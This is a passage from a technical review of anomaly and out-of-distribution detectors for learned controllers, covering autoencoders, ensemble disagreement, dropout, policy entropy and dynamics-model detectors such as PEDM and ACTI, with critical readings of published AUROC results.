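The main applications to controllers date from 2017 to 2020, and all of them monitor camera images. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to check the camera images that a robot's learned network used for navigation. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot went back to a safe behaviour that did not depend on the network, and could collect new training data in the meantime. In familiar surroundings the robot moved 50 per cent faster than the safe baseline. This figure does not measure how well the autoencoder detects novelty, because the speed comes from the navigation network and any detector that raised no alarms in familiar places would have allowed it.

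Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, monitored a simulated emergency braking system that uses a reinforcement learning controller. A separate network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and the controller receives that distance and the car's speed. In one episode, rain increased the distance error to almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The rain is visible in the camera image, but a detector watching only the controller's inputs might have missed the problem, since an estimate that is wrong by 11 metres can still be within the normal range.

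Cai and Koutsoukos trained a variational autoencoder on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 (out of 100). The autoencoder produced several reconstructions of each new frame. The monitor used a conformal test to compare the squared error of each reconstruction with errors on 2,040 further clean images, then accumulated the evidence over time. They ran 200 episodes, and the rain rose above 20 in 92 of them. Depending on the settings, the monitor detected all 92 with an average delay of 18 to 20 frames, or just under a second, and raised between 0 and 2 false alarms in the other 108. These results are very good, but the conditions were favourable. Only the rain changed, an anomaly was defined as rain outside the training range, and they chose the alarm settings by searching for an average delay below 25 frames.

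In the other results, high reconstruction error did not always mean danger. In a normal episode, the evidence for an anomaly rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. In a second experiment, an attack used painted lines on the road to mislead a different driving network trained to imitate human drivers. The monitor detected the attack in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Every episode contained an attack, so this experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

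Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to predict crashes. Their monitor, SelfOracle, was applied to three driving networks that had learned to steer from human examples. The team ran 72 simulations, testing each network on three tracks in eight conditions: normal daylight, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. SelfOracle smoothed the reconstruction error over recent frames and compared it with a threshold fitted to clean driving. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

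They compared four autoencoders with a recurrent network that predicts the current frame from earlier ones. The results below use a threshold intended to give a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in normal conditions.

| Model | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple (one hidden layer) | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
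| Deep (five layers) | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Recurrent predictor | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |

The simplest autoencoder did nearly as well as the variational one, so the added complexity helped little here. The recurrent predictor ranked windows about as well as the best autoencoders but almost never raised an alarm, which suggests the problem was its threshold more than its score.

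The headline result of 77 per cent of failures predicted comes from the setting with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, although the paper's introduction gives the rate as 1 per cent. At the 1 per cent setting, the variational model predicted 56 per cent of failures. At the 5 per cent setting, only 28 per cent of its alarms in changed conditions came before a failure, since the car often drove through rain or fog without trouble. Stocco and colleagues also found that predictions remained useful six seconds ahead. They warn that this may result from the test design, because bad weather was present for much of each drive and could trigger an alarm long before a crash.

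### Does the monitor need to know the controller?

SelfOracle uses no information from inside the driving network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as the main criticism of SelfOracle, because the only link between the autoencoder and the driving network is their shared training set. The autoencoder can reconstruct an image poorly even when the driving network handles it well, as with the speed-limit sign. Chen, Yoon and Shao address this problem in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* by using what the prediction model has learned to decide whether an input is novel.

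More recent evidence suggests that a monitor may not need access to the controller's internal features. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors to predict failures in two driving systems. For a trajectory planner, a monitor that used the planner's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own state, the driving command and the planned trajectory reached 0.924. For a system that draws lane maps, the figures were 0.780 with internal features and 0.825 with the system's outputs alone. These monitors were trained on labelled failures, which an autoencoder does not have, so their scores can't be compared with SelfOracle's. But the results suggest that SelfOracle is limited more by having no information about what the controller is about to do than by having no access to the network's internals.

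### Reconstructing transitions and windows

In OOD-RL-Bench, the input to an autoencoder can be a single state, a transition or features of a time window. A transition autoencoder receives the action as well as the states before and after it, so it can in principle detect an action that has the wrong effect even when both states look normal. Its success depends heavily on the width of the bottleneck.

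Suppose a state s has unit variance, an action a is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the next state is s′ = s + 0.1a. A fault reverses the action's effect, so s′ = s − 0.1a. A linear autoencoder takes (s, a, s′) as input.

- With one code number, it keeps mainly the state, which appears twice in the input, and loses the action. Clean errors average about 1 and vary by about 0.2 from step to step. The fault adds 0.02, which is too little to notice.
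- With two code numbers, it captures the rule exactly. Clean steps have an error of zero and faulty steps have an error of 0.02, so the fault stands out, provided that sensor noise is small.
- With three code numbers, it copies every input, and the fault has no error at all.

An autoencoder detector works only if its bottleneck has an intermediate width, and on a real machine an engineer has to find that width without examples of the fault. The fault also changes the reconstruction error only slightly, because a single action moves the state very little and the squared error covers the whole transition.

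A window of time steps gives the autoencoder the context to detect jitter or a frozen sensor, which can look normal at any one moment. However, a longer window makes the input larger, and one abnormal step makes up only a tenth of a ten-step window. The extra context did not help in the driving tests, where the recurrent predictor's AUROC was slightly below that of the variational autoencoder. This is unsurprising, since a single frame is enough to show rain or darkness.

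An autoencoder loses its main advantage over the density methods when each state has only eight numbers, as on LunarLander. Mittag and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.705 for their autoencoder over the nine perturbations, fifth of eight detectors, and it was not the best on any perturbation. It raised alarms 130 steps after onset on average. Even with a window of states, it would miss delayed readings once the jump at onset had passed, because they are otherwise clean data.

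## Ensemble disagreement

A monitor based on ensemble disagreement estimates how well the training data support a network's answer. An engineer trains several networks on the same kind of data, and the monitor raises an alarm when their answers to the same input differ too much.

The networks in an ensemble give nearly the same answer where training data were plentiful, but they have to extrapolate where data were scarce, and nothing makes them all do so in the same way. For example, the functions y = x and y = x² both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at x = 3 they give 3 and 9. If the networks choose the controller's actions, their spread measures how poorly the training data determine those actions. An autoencoder such as SelfOracle cannot measure this. Computing disagreement also doesn't require a density estimate, a distance between states or a choice of bottleneck width.

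### Ignorance and noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data cannot remove. Suppose gusts push a lander sideways by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A model that estimates the average push from four similar steps has a standard error of 0.02/√4 = 0.01, which falls to 0.001 with 400 steps. Models trained on separate sets of 400 steps will therefore nearly agree about the average push, although individual pushes still vary with a standard deviation of 0.02.

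If each member m of an ensemble predicts both a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ.

The first part is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic one. A monitor should use the epistemic estimate, because if the task was always windy, another windy day is no reason for an alarm.

In the gust example, the epistemic variance is inversely proportional to the number of similar steps. *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) bases its detector on the same relation, citing earlier work which found that a network's epistemic variance is roughly inversely proportional to the density of its training data. In theory, then, disagreement estimates density, and the networks determine which states count as similar.

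It can also draw on better data, because a value network learns from the clumsy flights made during training, which the density detectors' data did not include. A steep tilt that was common in those flights should cause little disagreement.

### Making the members differ

Identical networks trained identically would never disagree, so the engineer has to introduce differences. Bootstrap resampling gives each member its own training set by drawing n transitions at random, with replacement, from the n recorded. Some transitions appear several times in a set, and about 37 per cent do not appear at all. In a five-member ensemble, a transition that was recorded only once has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in all five training sets. If the data contain a hundred near-copies of it, every set will include dozens of them.

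Random initialisation makes ensemble members differ even when they all train on the same data. Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the data about equally well, and the starting weights influence which one training finds. These settings produce similar outputs near the training data but may produce different outputs elsewhere.

The score is usually the variance of the members' outputs. For M models that each predict a next state ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾, Mittag and colleagues use

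z = (1/M) × the sum over m of ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖²,

where s̄ is the average prediction. They regard this as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and not as a complete anomaly score.

Agreement among the members can be misleading because they can share a mistake. They usually have the same architecture and similar data, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The risk grows when the members share layers to save computation. Sedlmeier and colleagues, for example, used ten output heads on top of two shared hidden layers. If those layers discard an input variable, the heads' outputs cannot differ in response to a change in that variable.

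### Values, policies and dynamics

Members of a value ensemble estimate Q(s, a), the long-run reward of taking action a in state s. Their disagreement reflects uncertainty about how well the flight will go, which is close to what an operator wants to know. But the members can also agree in a dangerous state. If training included many crashes, they may all predict the same very low return for a lander tumbling towards the ground, so the monitor raises no alarm.

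Each member of a policy ensemble proposes an action, but disagreement among them is a poor sign of distribution shift where several actions are equally good. Two competent policies may steer round an obstacle on opposite sides even where training data is plentiful. Training several policies also multiplies the most resource-intensive part of building the controller, and each policy may learn to fly differently.

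Each model in a dynamics ensemble predicts the next state from the current state and action. An engineer can fit the ensemble to recorded flights after freezing the policy, without access to the policy's internals or reward. However, the ensemble's disagreement measures the uncertainty of its own models, which are separate from the policy. If the training data include only the finished policy's flights, the ensemble loses the benefit of data from clumsier ones. PEDM also trains an ensemble of dynamics models, but it scores their prediction error instead of their disagreement.

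### Dropout and policy entropy

Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, so repeated passes over the same input give different outputs. The variance of these outputs is the score. DropConnect removes random weights instead of units. Both methods store only one network but must run it many times per step.

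The difficulty is that dropout creates variation whether or not data are scarce. Take a single output that adds up terms wᵢxᵢ, and let dropout remove each term with probability p and enlarge the survivors to keep the average unchanged. The variance is

p/(1 − p) × the sum of (wᵢxᵢ)².

The formula includes the weights and the size of the input but not the amount of training data, so ten times as much data would leave the variance unchanged if it led to the same weights. Concrete dropout addresses part of this problem by learning the dropout rate for each layer, so the variance can in principle shrink with more training data.

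Policy entropy is cheaper still, because many policies already output a probability π(a | s) for each action. The entropy,

H = −(the sum over a of π(a | s) log π(a | s)),

is zero when the policy is certain of one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A policy that is indifferent between two equally good engines has an entropy of 0.69, however often it has met that state. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a policy's preference for one of two actions grows in proportion to a sensor reading, and an ordinary reading gives that action a probability of 0.62. A reading ten times as large raises the probability to 0.993, and the entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.04. The faulty reading makes the policy look more certain.

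Deep Q-networks, including the LunarLander policy in OOD-RL-Bench, output values instead of probabilities, so computing their entropy requires choosing a way to convert the values to probabilities. In recent generative robot policies with several distinct modes of behaviour, sampled actions can vary greatly from one time step to the next, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes. This variation is normal for these policies, so a monitor that treats it as epistemic uncertainty would raise false alarms.

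### Moving the landing pad

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested value ensembles on a small grid maze and on a version of LunarLander with a movable landing pad. They trained each controller for 10,000 episodes with the pad in the upper left, then moved the range of possible positions towards the lower right in five stages. The score was the variance of the ten heads' value estimates. In some versions, each head was trained on each example with probability 0.7, and in others every head was trained on all the data. They also added the output of a fixed, untrained network to the heads in some tests. The heads learn to cancel this "prior" where they have data, but on other inputs each head should fail to cancel it in a different way.

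The monitor raised an alarm when the score exceeded the clean average by more than one standard deviation. Sedlmeier and colleagues measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalous steps that trigger an alarm). Ensemble results generally improved as the pad moved further away, and the best ensemble, with the prior and partial data, reached an F1 of 0.903 on the most distant pads. Concrete dropout's results were erratic and showed no clear relation to the size of the change, and increasing the number of passes from 40 to 80 helped only somewhat. In the maze, the gap between the ensemble's uncertainty in the training layout and in a very different one widened as training went on, while dropout's did not.

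If the clean and anomalous sets were the same size, a monitor that always raised an alarm would score an F1 of 0.667. If the scores were also Gaussian, the chosen threshold would flag 16 per cent of clean steps, which would limit F1 to about 0.93 even if the monitor caught every anomaly. Under these assumptions, the F1 of 0.903 is close to the maximum possible at that threshold.

Detection was easy at the last stage, though, because the pad's horizontal position, which is part of the state, lay between 7 and 10, compared with 2 to 5 in training. A range check on that one number would have separated the two sets perfectly. At the first stage, if pad positions were evenly spread, 56 per cent of those labelled anomalous were within the training range, so no detector could have done well. Sedlmeier and colleagues also tested only deterministic tasks, which leaves open whether their ensembles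 can distinguish a lack of training data from noise.

### Changed physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared ensembles to dropout and DropConnect on three tasks. They changed physical quantities such as gravity in CartPole and in Pendulum, where the controller must swing a pole upright, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They evaluated the detectors only on changes that made the trained policy fail, so the results do not show how often the detectors would flag harmless changes.

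Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles performed best overall. The table lists each method's highest AUROC in any single trial and the change that produced it.

| Task | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.780 (a quarter of the force) | 0.992 (8 times the gravity) | 0.993 (4 times the pole length) |
| Pendulum | 0.727 (5 times the gravity) | 0.726 (5 times the pole length) | 0.619 (a tenth of the pole length) |
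| Pong | Not tested | 0.828 (Gaussian noise) | 0.910 (motion blur) |

The methods' scores come from different changes, so the rows are not directly comparable. The detailed CartPole results include one change shared by the ensemble and DropConnect, the longer pole, on which the ensemble averaged 0.883 over five trials and DropConnect 0.880. The ensemble's 0.993 came from a single trial, and the other four scored between 0.826 and 0.870. But its scores varied less from trial to trial than DropConnect's, which matters to an engineer who will train the monitor only once.

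Pendulum is an exception to the overall conclusion, since dropout did better there. Even there, dropout's uncertainty often exceeded the alarm threshold in the middle of a normal episode. Pendulum used a different learning algorithm from the other two tasks, and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that this may matter, but they call for more experiments to confirm it.

The Pong results are the clearest evidence for ensembles, but they also show that greater unfamiliarity does not guarantee greater disagreement. On the same blurred images, the ensemble scored 0.910 and DropConnect 0.707. As the blur grew stronger, however, the ensemble's best score fell to 0.861 and then 0.841. As the pixels grew coarser, it fell from 0.823 to 0.634. A badly degraded image may contain so little information that the networks all produce similar outputs.

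Both studies compared ensembles only with forms of dropout, not with Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, an autoencoder or the prediction error of a dynamics model. They support choosing an ensemble over dropout, but they can't show that uncertainty is the best thing to monitor.

Mittag and colleagues tested an ensemble of dynamics models against those rival detectors. On LunarLander, it came fourth of eight detectors with a mean AUROC of 0.720, just behind kernel density (0.730). In their six-task study, it averaged 0.864, about the same as an autoencoder (0.861). The prediction error of a single dynamics model averaged 0.911 with a fifth as many parameters. How a value ensemble would rank in such a comparison remains unknown.

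### Five models and a weakened actuator

The prediction error of one dynamics model can reveal more than the disagreement among five. For example, a cart is at position 0, and the policy applies a push that normally moves it to about 0.1. Five models predict next positions of 0.098, 0.101, 0.100, 0.102 and 0.099, with a mean of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.0014.

A fault then halves the actuator's effect, and the cart moves only to 0.050. The forward prediction error, the gap between the predicted and observed next states, is about 0.05, or 35 times the spread of the models' predictions. But the disagreement remains 0.0014, the same as on a clean step, because the score depends only on the state and the commanded action. Adding more models would not help, and better models would agree more closely on the same wrong prediction.

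The outcome of one step becomes the input to the next, so the fault may soon carry the system into unfamiliar states, where the models might disagree. Whether it does depends on the task. If the cart has to travel to position 1, it now needs twenty pushes instead of ten, but the positions it passes through may all be familiar, so the models can agree throughout the journey.

Suppose gravity adds 1 metre per second to a lander's fall every second, and the main engine normally removes 2. If a fault halves the engine's strength, it removes only 1, so firing it keeps the speed constant. The lander then approaches the ground at the speed it had when braking began, a combination of height and speed that does not occur in fault-free flights. The ensemble's models should disagree at this point, but the alarm comes after the fault has put the craft in danger.

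If a frozen policy always takes the same action in a given state, the state alone determines the ensemble's disagreement, even though the models also take the action as input. During a live fault, the monitor can therefore detect only unfamiliar states. Like the density methods, it can miss the fault when the policy keeps the states ordinary.

The six-task results for scaled dynamics fit this account. In Acrobot, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.587, close to Mahalanobis distance (0.537) and far below the prediction error of a single model (0.868). In Breakout, even Mahalanobis distance reached 0.835, and disagreement (0.843) and prediction error (0.833) scored about the same.

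## Dynamics-model detectors

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A dynamics-model detector compares that prediction with the state the machine reaches and uses the difference, called the forward prediction error, as the anomaly score. In the weakened-cart example, this error revealed the fault on the first push, while the disagreement among the models did not change.

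A change in the physics or in an actuator changes the effects of actions before it changes which states the machine visits. A good policy may then correct for the disturbance and keep the states ordinary for the rest of the episode, but its actions still have unexpected results. In the CartPole experiment by Haider and colleagues, the policy kept the cart and pole in familiar states. Detectors that used states alone did little better than guessing, but PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.96.

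The method also needs no manual labeling, because every clean transition includes the next state that the model learns to predict. Learned dynamics models lose accuracy quickly when they predict many steps ahead, but a monitor can predict one step at a time, starting each prediction from a fresh observation. Prashant and colleagues use a learned transition model in the same way and add a statistical guarantee.

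A dynamics-model detector can detect a fault only after it affects the outcome of a step. For example, a lander with a weak main engine produces no unusual error while that engine is off.

### PEDM step by step

PEDM stands for "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model". Haider and colleagues build and run it as follows:

1. Run the frozen policy under normal conditions and record its transitions. They recorded 50 episodes per task and used 45 to train the models and five to set a threshold.
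2. Train five networks from different random starting weights, each on its own bootstrap sample of the transitions. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for every variable of the next state.
3. During deployment, give the current state and the policy's action to all five networks, and draw 200 possible next states from each network's Gaussian.
4. When the real next state arrives, compute the error of each of the 1,000 samples. This is the squared difference between the sample and the real state, averaged over the state variables.
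5. Combine the 1,000 errors into one score by keeping the smallest.

The networks learn by minimizing the negative log likelihood of the recorded next states. For one variable with observed value s′, this loss is

½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

The first term penalizes a wide predicted spread, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with that spread. If a network's predictions are typically off by 0.1, the loss, leaving out the constant, is about 45 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.01, −1.8 for 0.1, and 0 for 1. Training therefore pushes each network to predict the likely size of its error as well as what will happen.

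### Keeping the smallest error

The last step matters because some normal transitions are hard to predict. Take two steps of a flight, and look at one state variable:

- On a gusty but clean step, the networks correctly predict a standard deviation of 0.1.
- On a calm but faulty step, they predict a standard deviation of 0.01, and the real outcome is 0.05 away from their mean.

If the score is the average error of the samples, the clean step scores about 0.02 and the faulty one 0.0026, so the detector wrongly ranks the clean step as more anomalous. The clean step's average error is higher because its outcome is unpredictable.

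With the smallest error, the clean step scores almost zero because at least one of the 1,000 samples falls very close to the real outcome. On the faulty step, the samples extend only about 0.032 from the mean, and the nearest one still misses by about 0.018, which gives a score of 0.0003. The faulty step now correctly scores higher than the clean one. Haider and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean, median and maximum, and the minimum performed best in all their evaluation scenarios. They explain that one correct prediction is enough to show that a transition is normal.

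Taking the minimum error over all samples can hide faults. In one dimension, it hides any deviation smaller than about three predicted standard deviations. A single poor network also hides a fault if it happens to predict the faulty outcome. With enough samples, the smallest error would approach zero for any outcome, though Haider and colleagues did not see this with 200 samples per network. Their tasks have 5 to 23 state variables, and a sample rarely matches all of them at once. With 20 independent variables, the nearest of 1,000 samples would still miss a typical clean state by roughly 0.8 standard deviations per variable.

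They also tried a score that needs no samples, the probability density of the observed state under the predicted Gaussians. It made little difference on CartPole (an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 0.96), but on HalfCheetah, which has 23 state variables, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Density compares each error with the predicted spread, so small mistakes in the spread add up over many variables. If a network predicts half the true standard deviation on some clean steps, the sum of squared standardized errors over 23 variables averages 92 on those steps instead of 23. The variance of the samples ignores the observed next state and failed as in the weakened cart example, scoring 0.49 on CartPole and 0.48 on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target.

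PEDM's ensemble and predicted variances seem to help most when the physics changes. In the six-task study by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM's average AUROC over the four perturbations common to all tasks was 0.917, against 0.911 for the error of one network that predicts a single value. The gap was much larger for scaled dynamics, with 0.948 against 0.868 on Acrobot and 0.790 against 0.686 on LunarLander.

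### Severe disturbances on four tasks

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on CartPole, HalfCheetah, Reacher and Pusher (an arm that pushes an object to a goal), all in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They applied five disturbances, one at a time: heavier or lighter body parts, actions multiplied by a constant, actions shifted by a constant, noisy actions, and an outside force on one part of the body. The severe versions changed the original values by up to 100 per cent. Each disturbance began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode. They ran 100 episodes for each type.

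The table gives AUROCs averaged over the severe disturbances. An isolation forest scores a state by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. An LSTM is a recurrent network that predicts the next state from earlier ones.

| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
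| Gaussian mixture | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isolation forest | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbours, states | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, whole transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, states | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LSTM, states and actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent quantile network | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

PEDM is the only detector that does well on every task. It beats the best alternative by 0.31 on CartPole, 0.12 on Reacher and 0.04 on Pusher, but only ties with it on HalfCheetah. Severe disturbances cut the policy's reward by 15 per cent on HalfCheetah, compared with 2 per cent on CartPole. Presumably the HalfCheetah's gait changed enough to make the states themselves unfamiliar, in which case the distance to the nearest clean states would be enough to detect the disturbances.

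The CartPole margin is also partly due to how Haider and colleagues measured it. They compared steps after onset with earlier steps from the same episodes. CartPole and Pusher episodes start with a short phase in which the machine moves to a stable position. These early states are rare in the clean data, so density methods give them high scores even though nothing is wrong. This lowers the methods' AUROC and helps explain how a detector can score 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

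A comparison that controls for time still supports the main argument. PEDM reached 0.948 on Acrobot with scaled dynamics, while Mittag and colleagues measured 0.537 for Mahalanobis distance on the same task. However, this artificial fault may be easier for a dynamics model to detect than a real change of mass.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

A detector that uses one-step prediction errors can miss a fault that grows slowly. Suppose an altimeter's offset increases by 0.01 metres at each step. A one-step model starts from the latest reading, which already includes the earlier drift, so its error reflects only the newest 0.01 metres. If normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the drift shifts the error by 0.2 standard deviations. The error of a forecast made 20 steps earlier reflects all 0.2 metres of drift since then. Its normal errors are larger too, but if they accumulate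 independently, their standard deviation grows only to 0.05 × √20 = 0.22 metres, so the drift shifts the error by 0.9 standard deviations.

Danesh and Fern built a detector that can look ahead in this way. Its main component is an implicit quantile network, which takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input. Given 0.9, the network should return a value that the next reading will fall below 90 per cent of the time. It learns to do this from an asymmetric loss, which at 0.9 penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Feeding in random numbers then produces samples of the next reading without assuming that its distribution is Gaussian.

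The networks are also recurrent, so they retain information from earlier readings, but they do not receive the action. To predict Δ steps ahead, the detector samples the next reading, feeds it back in as input, and repeats until it reaches that step. It runs the whole process eight times with each of five models. The anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the resulting 40 samples and the actual reading at that step.

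The experiments covered seven tasks and eight types of fault, with 10,000 clean episodes per task for training and 1,000 episodes for each type of fault. The average AUROC over all faults ranged across tasks from 0.85 to 0.89 with Δ = 1, and from 0.81 to 0.86 with Δ = 10. Longer horizons greatly improved the detection of sensor drift but made sensor shutdowns harder to detect. For changes in the dynamics, a horizon of one step worked slightly better than 10 or 20.

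Memory and multiple models both helped. Replacing the memory with a fixed window of past readings reduced the one-step AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot. Using one model instead of five reduced it by 3 to 8 points on every task.

A longer horizon may also delay the alarm. Danesh and Fern state that the delay must be at least Δ steps and report that delays usually grew by about that much. However, their formula does not make this delay unavoidable, because it compares the current reading with a forecast made Δ steps earlier, and a sensor that suddenly jumps would disagree with that forecast immediately. With Δ = 1, the detector's average delay was between 3 and 7 steps, but it raised alarms on 7 to 17 per cent of clean steps.

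These figures need caution because they are inconsistent. On LunarLander, one table gives an average AUROC of 1.00 for the four sensor faults and 0.82 for the four dynamics faults, so the overall average should be 0.91, but another table gives 0.86 for the same setting. A perfect average over the sensor faults is also inconsistent with the poor one-step results on drift that Danesh and Fern describe. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, and the recurrent quantile network scored between 0.42 and 0.67 on their own severe disturbances.

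An effect of the horizon on drift detection is still plausible. When Haider and colleagues ran PEDM on the same sensor faults, it detected Gaussian noise almost perfectly on all seven tasks (0.99 or higher) but scored only 0.57 for drift on CartPole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah. The drift hardly affected the reward on HalfCheetah, so it may have been hard to detect partly because it was small.

### Forward and reverse likelihoods

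A second weakness of prediction error is that it also rises on normal steps that are hard to predict, such as a touchdown. Mittag and colleagues tried to remove this effect with action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI), a detector that predicts each transition both forwards and backwards. The idea came from fluctuation theorems in physics, which compare the probability of a process with that of its time reversal. If a touchdown is hard to predict in both directions, subtracting one likelihood from the other should cancel the difficulty and leave the anomaly.

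ACTI trains two small networks on clean data. The forward network predicts the change from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, given sₜ and the action. The reverse network predicts the change from sₜ₊₁ back to sₜ, given sₜ₊₁ and the same action. The detector treats the errors of each network as Gaussian, with a covariance estimated from clean data, which turns each prediction into a likelihood (q_f for the forward network and q_r for the reverse one). Their contrast is

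iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

The detector then calibrates the contrast for each time step. Another 20 clean episodes give a mean μ(t) and a standard deviation σ(t) for every step t, and the calibrated score is

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)|/σ(t).

The final anomaly score averages zₜ over the latest 20 steps.

The full detector reached an average AUROC of 0.958 over six tasks and four perturbations, 0.041 higher than PEDM. Mittag and colleagues changed one component at a time to find out why. One of the controls, ACTI-Forward, kept the same calibration and averaging but used only the forward network. The figures for averaging and calibration come from a middle level of severity, and the others are averages over five levels.

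| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrating at each time step instead of once overall | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Giving the networks the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Adding the reverse network to ACTI-Forward | −0.002 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Adding a distance score for unfamiliar state-action pairs | −0.001 | +4.7 |

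The reverse network, which was the original idea, brought no detectable benefit. ACTI-Forward raised alarms slightly sooner than the full detector, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using it instead. They suggest that per-step calibration had already removed the difficulty the contrast was meant to cancel, and that the two networks make related errors because they learn from the same transitions.

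The weakened cart shows how serious that second problem can be. The forward network predicts a change of +0.1 when the actual change is +0.05, and the reverse network predicts −0.1 when the actual change is −0.05, so both are off by 0.05. If their normal errors have the same variance, both likelihoods fall by the same amount. The subtraction then cancels the effect of the fault as well, and the contrast stays at zero.

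On real tasks the two networks are not exact mirror images, so the contrast still responds to faults, but apparently not in a consistent direction. On Breakout, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.491 and its negative had 0.548. Only the size of its deviation from normal was informative, with an AUROC of 0.922.

Averaging helped most because normal errors fluctuate from step to step while these faults persist. If the errors were independent, averaging 20 of them would reduce their random variation by a factor of 4.5. All the test faults lasted until the end of the episode, which favours averaging; the clean steps around a brief fault would dilute its effect on the score. Averaging could also be applied to PEDM, whose score Mittag and colleagues describe as the error of a single step. PEDM's deficit of 0.041 is about the size of the gain from averaging, so an averaged PEDM might close most of the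 gap.

Per-step calibration had little effect on AUROC but made alarms much faster. If prediction errors always peak at touchdown, a single threshold for the whole flight has to be high enough to tolerate that peak, whereas per-step calibration allows a lower threshold at other steps. But the method requires episodes to follow a similar timetable. If one lander touches down at step 250 and another at step 320, the peak is spread over many steps. A robot that runs all day also has no natural step number to calibrate against.

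### Why the action adds so little

Including the action as an input yields a gain of only 0.010, which is surprising because the argument for dynamics models is that they model the effects of actions. The gain is small because the tested policies nearly always take the same action in the same state. If the next state is f(s, a) and the policy always chooses a = π(s), a model without the action can learn f(s, π(s)) directly. On the policy's own transitions, it makes the same predictions as a model given the action, so a weakened actuator produces the same error in both.

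Including the action as a model input would matter more for a policy that varies its behaviour. Suppose that in some state a policy pushes a cart left or right with equal probability, so the cart moves by −0.1 or +0.1. A Gaussian model without the action predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the actuator then loses half its strength, the cart moves by −0.05 or +0.05. These movements are closer to the predicted mean, so the model scores the faulty steps as more normal than the clean ones. A model that takes the action as input predicts +0.1 after a push to the right and detects the shortfall immediately.

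Mittag and colleagues replaced only 5 per cent of the policy's choices with random actions on tasks with discrete actions, and added a small amount of noise to continuous actions. Including actions in the detector did not improve detection even when a fault changed the effect of one particular action. On Breakout, ACTI detected this fault with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.897 for the version without actions.

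One exception is LunarLander with delayed observations, where the AUROC was 0.517 without the action and about 0.68 with it. The delayed states still follow one another normally, but the recorded actions belong to later moments, so the action provides information that the states do not. The 0.010 figure covers three sensor faults and a stuck actuator, but not observation delay.

For policies like these, the benefit comes mainly from comparing the prediction with the next state. Haider and colleagues attribute PEDM's sensitivity to its conditioning on the action, but their LSTM results suggest that this explains only a small part of it. Giving the LSTM the action raised its AUROC on CartPole from 0.55 to 0.64, still far below PEDM's 0.96.

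### Large errors without a fault

Mittag and colleagues point out that a large prediction error can mean that the transition is abnormal, the model is too small, or the outcome is inherently hard to predict. Contact with the ground is a common example of the last case, because a tiny difference in height determines whether a foot lands on this step or the next.

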